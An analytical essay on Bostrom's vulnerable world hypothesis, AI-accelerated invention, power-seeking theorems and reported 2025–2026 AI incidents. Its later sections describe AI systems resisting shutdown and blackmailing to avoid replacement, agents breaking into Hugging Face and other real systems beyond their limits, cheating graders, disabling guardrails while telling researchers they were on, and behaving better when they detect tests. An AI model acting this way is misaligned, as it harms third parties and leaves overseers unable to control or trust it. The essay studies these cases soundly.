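In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass.

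Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret. But his colleagues would not have stopped publishing unless he told them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. If he had persuaded President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside government laboratories, the students who had to leave their courses would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Scientists in other countries would have made the discovery independently.

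Once bombs had destroyed a few cities, governments might have tried to confiscate all the glass and batteries. In the optimistic version of Bostrom's story, people abandon the cities, live without electricity and risk execution on the spot for owning banned materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can put a bomb together any more. The survivors' descendants remember how the bomb works, so the danger returns as soon as they learn to make glass and electricity again.

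The energy in such a large explosion is inexpensive. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) points out that a one-kiloton explosion releases about 4 trillion joules, which would cost roughly $50,000 as electricity. Bombs are hard to make because they need special material, a fact that nobody in 1933 had chosen or could have changed. The thought experiment shows that humanity's safety depended on this fact, but it doesn't show that any real weapon is as easy to make as the imagined one.

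### What the hypothesis claims

Bostrom states the hypothesis as a conditional. If technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- Preventive policing is limited. States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
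- Global governance is limited. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems or protect global commons, particularly when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Even well-run countries fit this description. They all forbid murder, and none has managed to stop it.

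Bostrom sets a high threshold for devastation: at least 15 per cent of humanity dead, or world GDP down by more than half for over a decade. He notes that 15 per cent is more than double the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. World GDP fell by perhaps 15 per cent in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years. He still set the threshold well short of extinction, because he wanted to know what would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic changes in the world order.

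The existential-risk version, which Bostrom calls x-VWH, is usually a much stronger claim. It holds that at some level of technology, an existential catastrophe happens by default. A plague from which the survivors recovered would not count as one.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilisation might avoid devastation by leaving the semi-anarchic condition in time. Under the hypothesis, the dangerous technology could arrive in 2030 or in the year 3000, so no number of safe centuries would refute the hypothesis. Nielsen says that nobody can test it in the usual sense. Even if someone invented a cheap technology that wiped everyone out, that would not prove that the disaster had been nearly inevitable.

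In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) therefore prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous harm but could not threaten humanity's existence. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. He thinks bioengineering has since brought world-changing destruction plausibly within reach of smaller groups with far fewer resources. Vulnerability also depends on what else a society has. Fire, for example, is far more dangerous in a town without fire engines or building codes.

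### Type-1: easy nukes

Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability, which differ in how the harm comes about. In a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. His main example is easy nukes. No single person in that scenario could destroy civilisation, but hundreds might each destroy a city without coordinating or even knowing of one another. Their motives might include hatred, revenge, extortion, delusions or curiosity.

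The more destructive a weapon is, the harder it can be to make and still devastate civilization. If making one small nuclear bomb took as much work as making the pathogen in "moderately easy bio-doom", most cities would probably survive.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a residual that no punishment could deter. To see what this implies, take a weapon that would devastate civilisation if anyone used it even once. Suppose that N people are capable of using it and that a share p of them would. Each person has a probability of 1 − p of not using it, so the chance that nobody does is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. When p is small, this is almost exactly exp(−Np). The chance that at least one person uses the weapon is therefore about 1 − exp(−Np). With p at one in a million, the results are:

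| Capable people (N) | Expected number who would use it (Np) | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 300,000 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |

The numbers of capable people are only illustrations. The calculation assumes that everyone is equally likely to be dangerous, that each person decides independently, and that everyone who tries succeeds. It covers however long it takes those who would use the weapon to do so, which could be a year or a lifetime.

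Changing these assumptions can greatly change the result. If police or incompetence stopped nine attempts in ten, the chance with 3 million capable people would fall from 95 to 26 per cent. It would also fall to 26 per cent if dangerous people always acted together in groups of ten, although a group might be more likely to succeed than one person. The most uncertain number is p, because one in a million is a guess. If the true figure were one in 100 million, the chance with 3 million capable people would be only 3 per cent.

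The calculation also assumes that one use is enough. If each attack instead killed a million people, it would take more than 1,200 attacks to kill 15 per cent of humanity, but 3 million capable people would be expected to carry out only about three. If everyone alive were capable, there would be about 8,000 attackers. This is why a city-destroying weapon has to be very easy to make before it counts as a Type-1 vulnerability.

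Making people less violent would reduce the risk only modestly. Halving p in the example with 3 million people lowers the chance from 95 to 78 per cent. Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would reduce Type-1 risk in general by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. A new weapon that let an average person kill at least a million people might just as easily let them kill a billion, or everyone. With so wide a range, the size of the residual is unlikely to be within a factor of two of the number needed for devastation, so halving it would probably not change the outcome.

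### Type-2a: safe first strike

Other vulnerabilities don't require anyone to have apocalyptic motives. In Type-2a, powerful actors such as states can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so. Bostrom's example is a version of the Cold War in which striking first was safe.

In the real Cold War, both superpowers eventually hid missiles in submarines, so whoever attacked could expect retaliation. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track, one nuclear explosion could wreck other warheads over a wide area, and nobody could detect a missile launch in time to respond. The country that struck first might then have survived more or less intact while destroying its rival.

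Fear alone could have started a war in those conditions. Suppose a government thinks it would lose a tenth as much by striking first as it would in a surprise attack. If it puts the chance of a surprise attack above 10 per cent, striking first looks like the better choice. Its rival can make the same calculation, which gives each of them more reason to expect an attack. Hidden submarines make striking first ruinous too, so it no longer looks like the better choice.

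Greed could also create an incentive to attack. Bostrom notes that some scholars credit the long peace between rich countries partly to the falling profits of conquest. A technology that made land or raw materials much more valuable could reverse that decline.

### Type-2b: worse global warming

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined damage devastates civilisation, though no one could do this alone. Bostrom imagines a world in which greenhouse gases warm the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. In this world, fossil fuels are cheaper, clean energy is harder to develop, and the warming might stay hidden for years before temperatures rise sharply.

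He concedes that such a sensitive climate would probably have prevented humans from evolving, because the air once held about ten times as much carbon dioxide as it does now. An artificial chemical is a less far-fetched example. CFCs damage the ozone layer and are also potent greenhouse gases. If industry had needed far more of them and their effect on the climate had been slow to appear, they might have caused a similar disaster.

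The temptation to take a destructive action need not be large. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a small share of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. Judging by how little most people give to global charity, he suspects that a saving of under 1 per cent would be enough to tempt half the world. He acknowledges that people might give up more to avoid causing harm than they give to do good.

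A society has to enforce its rules more thoroughly against Type-1 vulnerabilities than against Type-2b ones. A government can tolerate a few polluters who break the rules, because global warming requires many of them, but even one person releasing a sufficiently deadly pathogen would be catastrophic.

### Type-0: surprising strangelets

A technology could also devastate civilisation by accident. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, wondered whether a nuclear explosion might set off a reaction that burned up the air or the sea. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations. The physicists concluded that this would not happen, and the first nuclear test, in 1945, proved them right.

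American scientists got a different calculation wrong in 1954, when they tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific in the Castle Bravo test. They expected a yield of 6 megatons, and no more than 8, because they thought only lithium-6, one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb, would contribute to the explosion. The other kind, lithium-7, contributed even more, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

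Bostrom combines the two stories into "Castle Bravissimo", a scenario in which the atmosphere can catch fire, the physicists miss this as easily as they missed the effect of lithium-7, and life on Earth ends in 1945. It seems to be what he calls a Type-0 vulnerability, in which a technology carries a hidden risk and discovering the technology leads by default to accidental devastation.

But it isn't a clean example of a Type-0 vulnerability. For that, Bostrom requires bad luck, meaning that the people in charge would have gone ahead even if they had been able to coordinate, because they mistakenly thought the benefits outweighed the risk. Suppose the physicists had put the chance of ignition at 1 per cent and needed another ten years to find out whether it was really zero. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted to wait, but they might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that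 Hitler would not wait. The disaster would then have resulted partly from a failure to coordinate, as in Type-2a, even though nobody wanted it.

His clearer example is "surprising strangelets", in which a particle physics experiment starts a reaction that turns ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists have concluded that the chance of this is negligible, but they could have made a mistake, as the designers of Castle Bravo did. If experts put a risk at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such estimates contains a serious error, the chance of an error may matter more than the risk they calculated.

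### Where AI fits

Bostrom mentions AI only briefly in his paper, but it could contribute to every type of vulnerability.

As a tool, AI could increase the number of people capable of mass destruction. Suppose that 30,000 specialists could make a particular pathogen and that an AI tutor enabled 3 million people to do so. On the assumptions in the table, the chance of an attack would rise from 3 to 95 per cent without anyone becoming more violent. The share of capable people who are dangerous might also rise, because specialists spend years among colleagues who could notice that something was wrong, and people taught by an AI might not.

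The cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to bring about the apocalypse, had over 10,000 members by the mid-1990s. Some were trained scientists, yet the cult's chemical and biological attacks killed dozens of people rather than millions. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) worries that superintelligence would increase "the supply of apocalyptic competence". He cites a 2023 experiment in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group retrained a freely available language model for only a few hundred dollars, making it far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. Better advice doesn't guarantee a working virus, but the experiment suggests that a developer can't rely on safeguards in a model that anyone can download and alter.

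A race to build AI could create a Type-2a vulnerability. Suppose the leading company thinks launching its superintelligence now would carry a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that another year of work would cut this to 1 per cent. If it expects a rival to launch within months at a 30 per cent risk, launching first can look like the responsible choice. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would have faced a similar choice in Castle Bravissimo.

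Bostrom describes another Type-2a danger, in which rulers kill much of their own population. Today that would provoke revolts and wreck the economy, but AI police and robot workers could remove both obstacles. He adds that such rulers would have less reason to do it, because the police could keep them in power without mass killing and the robots would make it cheap to give everyone a good life. This is more reassuring about rulers who care only about staying in power than about those who hate part of their population.

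Gradual disempowerment resembles a Type-2b vulnerability because each company that replaces its staff with AI adds a little to a problem that none of them intends. By Bostrom's definition, though, it would count as devastation only if enough people died or the economy collapsed.

AI could also cause a hidden accident. Suppose that every government and company agreed to wait until a superintelligence had passed strict tests, and that a misaligned system passed them by deceiving its makers. Launching it would cause a Type-0 disaster. If a company launched the same system early to beat a rival, the disaster would be Type-2a. An agreement to end the race would prevent the second disaster but not the first. Researchers already expect some risk from misaligned AI, so only the danger of this particular system would be hidden.

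### A century of inventions in a decade

AI could also speed up invention. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that the research effort AI could supply is growing at least 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent. Once AI can do nearly all the thinking that research requires, total research effort would grow far faster than it ever has.

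Progress grows more slowly than research effort because new ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold in that time. In their conservative scenario, effort grows ten-million-fold, enough for more than 300 years of progress.

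That calculation counts only the thinking in research, which also needs equipment, physical labour and experiments that nobody can rush, such as drug trials in people. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some fields rely mostly on reasoning and simulation, and that AI could get much more out of each experiment. This makes a large acceleration plausible, but estimating its size requires judgements about bottlenecks that their model leaves out.

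To show what such a pace would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century happening ten times as fast. The first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course. Because people's minds would not speed up along with technology, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the century at its actual pace while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

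The destructive technologies that worry them include bioweapons, drone swarms, nanotechnology and weapons nobody has thought of yet. In terms of the urn, AI would let people draw the balls faster without changing their colours. If each year of progress at today's pace had a 0.5 per cent chance of producing a black ball, a century of it would have about a 39 per cent chance. Squeezing the same progress into a decade would leave that chance unchanged, but people would have a tenth of the time to notice the danger and respond. AI would speed up protective inventions too, though perhaps not equally, because a vaccine, unlike a weapon, normally has to go through trials in people.

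### Why aligning AI would not remove the danger

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the idea that everything depends on alignment. An aligned superintelligence might solve many of the other problems, but some could arrive before it does. Nielsen goes further, arguing that the main danger is the power superintelligence would give people, whether or not they kept control of it.

Nielsen starts from the claim that any deep understanding of the world can serve both good and bad ends. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and modern materials, but it also helped physicists build nuclear weapons. Similarly, an AI that understood biology well enough to design cures would also understand how to design diseases. Its makers could train it to refuse dangerous requests, but armies and companies would want versions without those limits, and other people would remove the limits themselves. Nielsen thinks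 unrestricted AI will always be easier to build, because an AI that seeks the truth has a fixed target in the world itself, while people disagree about which truths an AI should withhold.

*Which Future?* compares aligning an AI to making matches that can't start dangerous fires. Societies have reduced the danger of fire by changing the world around the match, with fire-resistant materials, alarms and building codes, and have never relied on safe matches. By 2014, the United States was spending over $300 billion a year on fire safety.

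One objection is that an aligned superintelligence could foresee which research was dangerous and decline to do it. That would help only if other people's systems also declined, or if someone could stop them. Nielsen allows an exception if a single organisation with an aligned superintelligence dominates everyone else, but he regards that as totalitarian. He also considers the reply that someone in 5000 BCE would have expected disaster if they had known how much destructive power people would one day have, yet laws and institutions improved enough to prevent it. He agrees they helped a lot, but thinks it foolish to assume they will improve fast enough this time.

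Nielsen treats an AI takeover as a special case of the vulnerable world, in which the superintelligence is itself the black ball. Grouping the two dangers together makes it easier to forget that they need different remedies. An AI that already ran the power stations and the robots could take over without inventing a new weapon.

Nielsen also claims, more provocatively, that many people who work on alignment at AI companies have made catastrophe more likely. His main example is a technique that trains AI on people's ratings of its answers. It made ChatGPT polite enough to become a hugely successful product, and that success helped set off the race to superintelligence. He says he desperately hopes he is wrong. He has a strong case that alignment alone would not be enough, since one obedient AI can't prevent the misuse of another. It is much harder to judge whether alignment work has done more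 harm than good, because that depends on how quickly companies would have built powerful AI without it and how dangerous that AI would have been.

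## Do AI systems seek power against their makers' wishes?

An AI could help someone make a weapon without pursuing any goal of its own, but to take over, it would have to gain power that its makers never meant it to have. Bostrom and Carlsmith expect a capable AI to seek such power, since power is useful for almost any goal. Researchers have since examined how much that argument proves, and in 2025 and 2026 they could also compare it with many cases of real misbehaviour by AI systems.

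### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Alexander Turner and his co-authors put the argument into mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They imagine an agent in a world with a limited number of states. Each action moves the agent to another state, each state carries a reward, and the agent follows the plan that earns the most reward over time. A state's "power" is roughly the reward such an agent could earn from there, averaged over many possible sets of rewards.

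Suppose a robot can either let someone switch it off or stay on. Being switched off leads to one final state, while staying on lets it choose among three others, and its reward depends only on the final state. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. "Off" gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so the robot does better by staying on in the other 18, or 75 per cent. If staying on gave it a choice of 99 final states, it would do better by staying on in 99 per cent of cases.

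The theorem generalises this example. Suppose the options that follow one action include a copy of all the options that follow another. Then, across all the ways of assigning any given set of rewards to the states, the first action is the best choice at least as often as the second.

This result assumes that the agent plans perfectly and knows how its world works. The two sets of options must also match in the right way, which they often don't if actions have random results or the agent can undo them. Most importantly, the 75 per cent is a share of possible reward arrangements, not of real robots. Developers don't choose rewards at random. If they succeed in giving a robot the goal of switching off when asked, they have chosen one of the 6 arrangements in which it switches off.

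The theorem's definition of "power" is also very broad. It covers the robot that keeps its options open by staying on, even though nobody else loses anything, and it would equally cover a hiker who steps back from a cliff.

### From useful to dangerous

*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* follows the philosopher Dmitri Gallow in separating two claims that people often conflate. The first is that power would be useful for a wide range of goals, and the second adds that superintelligent agents will actually pursue it.

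David Thorstad, another philosopher, thinks even the second claim may be too weak to support the fear of takeover. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that none of the leading defences establishes one. An AI that wants a little more computing time is seeking power, but a takeover requires one that seeks enough power to disempower humanity. Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), criticised attempts to prove instrumental convergence mathematically.

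In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that an agent with random desires would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, and towards keeping the desires it has. But it would be no more likely to prefer a particular plan to seize power than any other complete plan. Power-seeking would be common only if more of the possible plans involved it. That may well be true, because an agent that controls more of the world has more options afterwards, but the size of the effect depends on which plans are available.

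In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes that the claim that they will contains some truth but may not predict much, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they bring. For example, whether a billion dollars brings more power than a seat in a government depends on what the agent wants to do. Ranking gets easier as an agent approaches total control, which would serve nearly any goal better than the alternatives. The claim is therefore least useful for predicting how today's AI will behave, and more worrying for an AI that could realistically take over.

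### Three explanations for misbehaviour

When an AI breaks a rule, it may be trying too hard to do its job, trying to get a good score, or trying to gain power. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What the AI is after | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Overzealous work | Finishing the task | It breaks rules that get in the way, but stops when it has finished or when someone makes the limits clear |
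| Learned cheating | A passing mark | It goes after whatever decides the mark, and fakes success if it can't do the task |
| Pursuit of power as such | Lasting control or resources | It takes more access than it needs, keeps it afterwards, hides this from people and resists shutdown |

An AI can learn to cheat through ordinary training. Developers often use a program to score the AI's work, and if a trick earns a high score, training makes the AI more likely to use it again.

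The explanations overlap, because power can be a means to either of the other aims. Bostrom's pi-calculating AI, for example, values power only as a means to calculating pi. Similarly, an AI that steals a password to cheat in a test is showing instrumental convergence on a small scale, even if it would have no use for the password after the test.

### Experiments and their critics

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of maths problems and warned that its computer would shut down before it finished. In 79 of 100 runs, o3 interfered with the shutdown. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, this fell to 7. An overzealous attempt to finish the problems explains most of the interference, since a clear instruction prevented it, but doesn't easily explain the remaining 7 runs.

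Anthropic tested self-preservation more directly the same year. It gave 16 models from several companies access to the email of a fictional firm. Each model learned that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. Some models tried blackmail even when their assigned goal didn't conflict with the firm's plans. This fits the pursuit of power better than either of the other explanations.

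Critics called this set-up contrived. The researchers had put the affair and the threat in the same inbox and made gentler responses unlikely to work, so blackmail was the obvious next step in the story. A model trained on a lot of fiction may simply have continued the plot. The experiment shows that models can choose blackmail, but we can infer almost nothing from the 96 per cent rate about how often they would do so in a real office.

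A test in October 2026 was artificial in another way. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account, reports that the company Trajectory Labs told about 40 agents to obtain the official answers to maths problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. The agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, whose benchmark supposedly contained the problems. In three hours they sent its staff 487 messages and tried more than 200 times to reach its private records, and some posed as employees. When the researchers moved them to a copy of the site, some noticed and found their way back to the real one. Trajectory Labs said that the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

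These agents were doing roughly what they were told, so the test is good evidence of overzealous work and of how little they treated other people's property as a reason to stop, but poor evidence of anything else. On long tasks, agents may misbehave without such provocation. According to a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), at least 16 per cent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. METR is a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI.

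### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents carried out an attack that nobody had designed on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what went wrong. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol.

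Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs in the test can't be hacked in the required way. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the work. But they believed that a marking program would read the records of their work and disqualify them, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face partly to find out how the marking program worked. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have got full marks with the answers they already had.

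Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the marking program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

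For about 60 of the 100, the main aim seemed to be understanding how the test was marked, and for about 30 it seemed to be finding solutions or other agents' work.

Learned cheating fits the evidence better than overzealous work does. Overzealous work was the natural explanation at first, when people thought that the agents were simply looking for answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that a Hugging Face employee who helped to write the company's report on the attack said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But many agents had already decided that their task was impossible and went on looking for ways to appear to have done it. They also knew that the attack was outside their instructions. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI says that the models were running with reduced safeguards and describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals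 of their assigned tasks".

Cheating alone doesn't explain why many agents risked or gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn how the marking worked. One coordinator even asked a volunteer to accept "permadeath". A researcher suggested that OpenAI had trained the agents to cooperate in some situations, which might explain this behaviour, but the investigators did not have permission to examine how training had shaped what the agents did.

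This self-sacrifice counts against a simple drive for self-preservation. So does the fact that some agents just waited for their access to come back when Hugging Face locked them out. The investigators found that agents rarely tried to hide from people. At least 20 per cent showed interest in tampering with the records of their own work, but they wanted to deceive the marking program. A few agents held back for ethical reasons. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher under false pretences. But only a handful considered alerting a human, and none did.

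Two-thirds of the sampled agents aimed to get shared infrastructure or credentials, as instrumental convergence would predict, though apparently mainly in order to cheat. Still, a group of agents can gather power for a shared aim even if no single agent has its own survival as a goal. An attack by such a group can harm its target even if the agents are only trying to get a good score.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the findings. Wijk and colleagues had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. The investigation also did not cover 13 to 19 July, when the agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems. That period would be a good place to look for agents seeking more control than they needed to pass the test.

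An OpenAI technical report describes agents communicating in unexpected ways in May, before the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company failed to act on several warnings. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

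### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September. In each, its staff had mistakenly connected a model to the internet during a hacking test. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* summarises them:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information on someone else's system after its attempts to abort had failed.
- Opus 4.7 attacked a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, and deleted records.
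- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before backing off.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that real systems installed.

The idea that the models were overzealous in their assigned work fits these cases fairly well, because they had been asked to attack something and hit the wrong victims. Two of them also tried to stop, whereas we would expect a model seeking power to continue.

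The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, saw similar behaviour in its own laboratory. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agents took unauthorised actions, including trying to trick a person into running malicious code. Hindustan Times counts 19 actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. These are totals rather than rates, and the two models would have misbehaved about equally often if Mythos 5 had made eight or nine times as many runs as Sol. Deceiving a person is more worrying than attacking a program, but the agents did it to get the results they sought in the test, so it isn't clear evidence that they wanted power for anything else.

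A case from December 2025 looks more like an attempt to gain resources. Researchers working with ROME, an agent connected to the Chinese company Alibaba, noticed it trying to mine cryptocurrency without permission. Instrumental convergence predicts that an AI would want money and computing power. But an agent might also start mining because it had seen many examples of people doing so, and the attempt alone doesn't show that it had any plan for the money.

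More cases came to light in the autumn. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes incidents involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical but took months to discover or disclose them. *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails* (Collins, 2026) reports that agents disabled their safeguards and then told researchers that the safeguards were still on. This looks more like power-seeking, because the agents misled people about a means of controlling them. However, an agent trying only to finish its work and look obedient might do the same.

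One incident fits none of the three explanations. On 17 October an OpenAI research model was writing a document about health and fitness when its working memory filled up and it replaced its notes with a summary. The summary was accurate, but the model began looking for a script about vehicle costs, which nobody had mentioned. It then wrote programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an outside address (Cornelißen 2026, *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie*). It never ran them, and OpenAI's monitoring detected the behaviour. Copying the emails would not have helped with the document or earned the model a better score, and it showed no sign of a larger plan. OpenAI suspects a side effect of training the model to resist malicious instructions, but isn't sure. Some misbehaviour may simply be a malfunction, though a malfunction in a very capable AI could still do great harm.

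California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Centrum.cz's Czech report *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* says the state alleges that OpenAI admitted internally to at least 80 cases in which agents exceeded their limits. OpenAI rejects the accusations as presented and objects to being singled out for an industry-wide problem. People also blamed AI that month for failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the American aviation authority, but investigators found ordinary technical faults, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

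In these cases, overzealous work and learned cheating explain most of what the agents did. There is much less evidence that agents wanted lasting control. That is reassuring about the motives of today's AI, but less so about the future, because in several cases agents broke into other people's systems just to pass a test. Developers can probably reduce cheating by making tests harder to cheat in and rewarding agents for admitting when they can't complete a task. They would also have to check that they weren't just teaching agents to cheat less visibly.

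### What developers' own tests show

OpenAI considers GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, its most aligned model, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra triggered about half as many warnings of severe misalignment as Sol. Astra also never tried to get round an automatic safeguard, while Sol tried 5 per cent of the time.

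OpenAI also reports in the card that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Companies monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes down before it acts, which is also how the investigators learned why agents attacked Hugging Face. If that reasoning becomes less informative, it will be harder to tell whether a misbehaving model is only cheating or is trying to seize power.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to its system card, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports, better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests, and more likely to show signs of recognising that it was being tested. Thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is falling behind on alignment, because more capable models are both harder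 to control and better at recognising tests.

A model that recognises tests can appear safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of tasks it believes are real and never when it suspects a test. If it spots 80 per cent of the tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 1 per cent. A newer model that spotted 96 per cent would score 0.2 per cent and look five times safer without having improved. In one version of its blackmail experiment, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those in which it concluded it was in a test.

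A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave worse than it would in real use. If it thinks everything around it is fictional, it may do things that it would refuse to do to real people, as may have happened when Opus 4.7 attacked a real business. *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a Ukrainian report from РБК-Україна, summarises an article on the problem that OpenAI published on 3 December. In one OpenAI study, the models most inclined to think about how they were being assessed obeyed warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. Awareness of tests therefore makes a model's scores less reliable, but doesn't always inflate them.

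Large tests can miss rare behaviour even if the model does not detect that it is being tested. Misbehaviour that occurs once in 100,000 tasks has about a 58 per cent chance of not appearing in a test of 54,000 tasks. If a company's agents did a million tasks a day, it would happen about ten times a day.

OpenAI now combines fixed tests, monitoring of real use, and AI "auditors" that try to provoke bad behaviour. It has also promised four outside organisations access to its models and training data. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether the models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions" and whether OpenAI would notice, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Outsiders have less reason than OpenAI to interpret unclear results in its models' favour, but they will also need tests that the models don't recognise as tests.

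## How quickly could AI capabilities grow?

How much time people have to develop better safety tests depends partly on how fast AI improves. Suppose that finding and fixing a dangerous flaw takes three months. If AI capabilities double every year, they will grow by about 19 per cent while engineers work on the flaw. If capabilities double every month, they will grow eightfold, and the fix may no longer suit the more capable AI.

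Faster growth also makes the same lead in time a larger lead in capability. A company six months ahead of its rivals has AI about 1.4 times as capable as theirs if capabilities double every year, but 64 times as capable if they double every month. If growth is that fast, a modest lead in time could give a company a decisive strategic advantage.

According to InfoCom's Greek report *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI's chief scientist), Jack Clark (Anthropic's co-founder) and others warn in a 2026 paper that years of AI progress could fit into months or less. They add that even the prospect of a decisive lead could start an international conflict. But they consider an intelligence explosion uncertain, because a shortage of hardware or diminishing returns to research could slow or prevent it.

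### Bostrom's relation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom reduced the question to one line:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into making an AI more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make progress with a given effort. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary, explains that Bostrom distinguished three speeds at which human-level AI might become superintelligent. A slow takeoff would take decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely.

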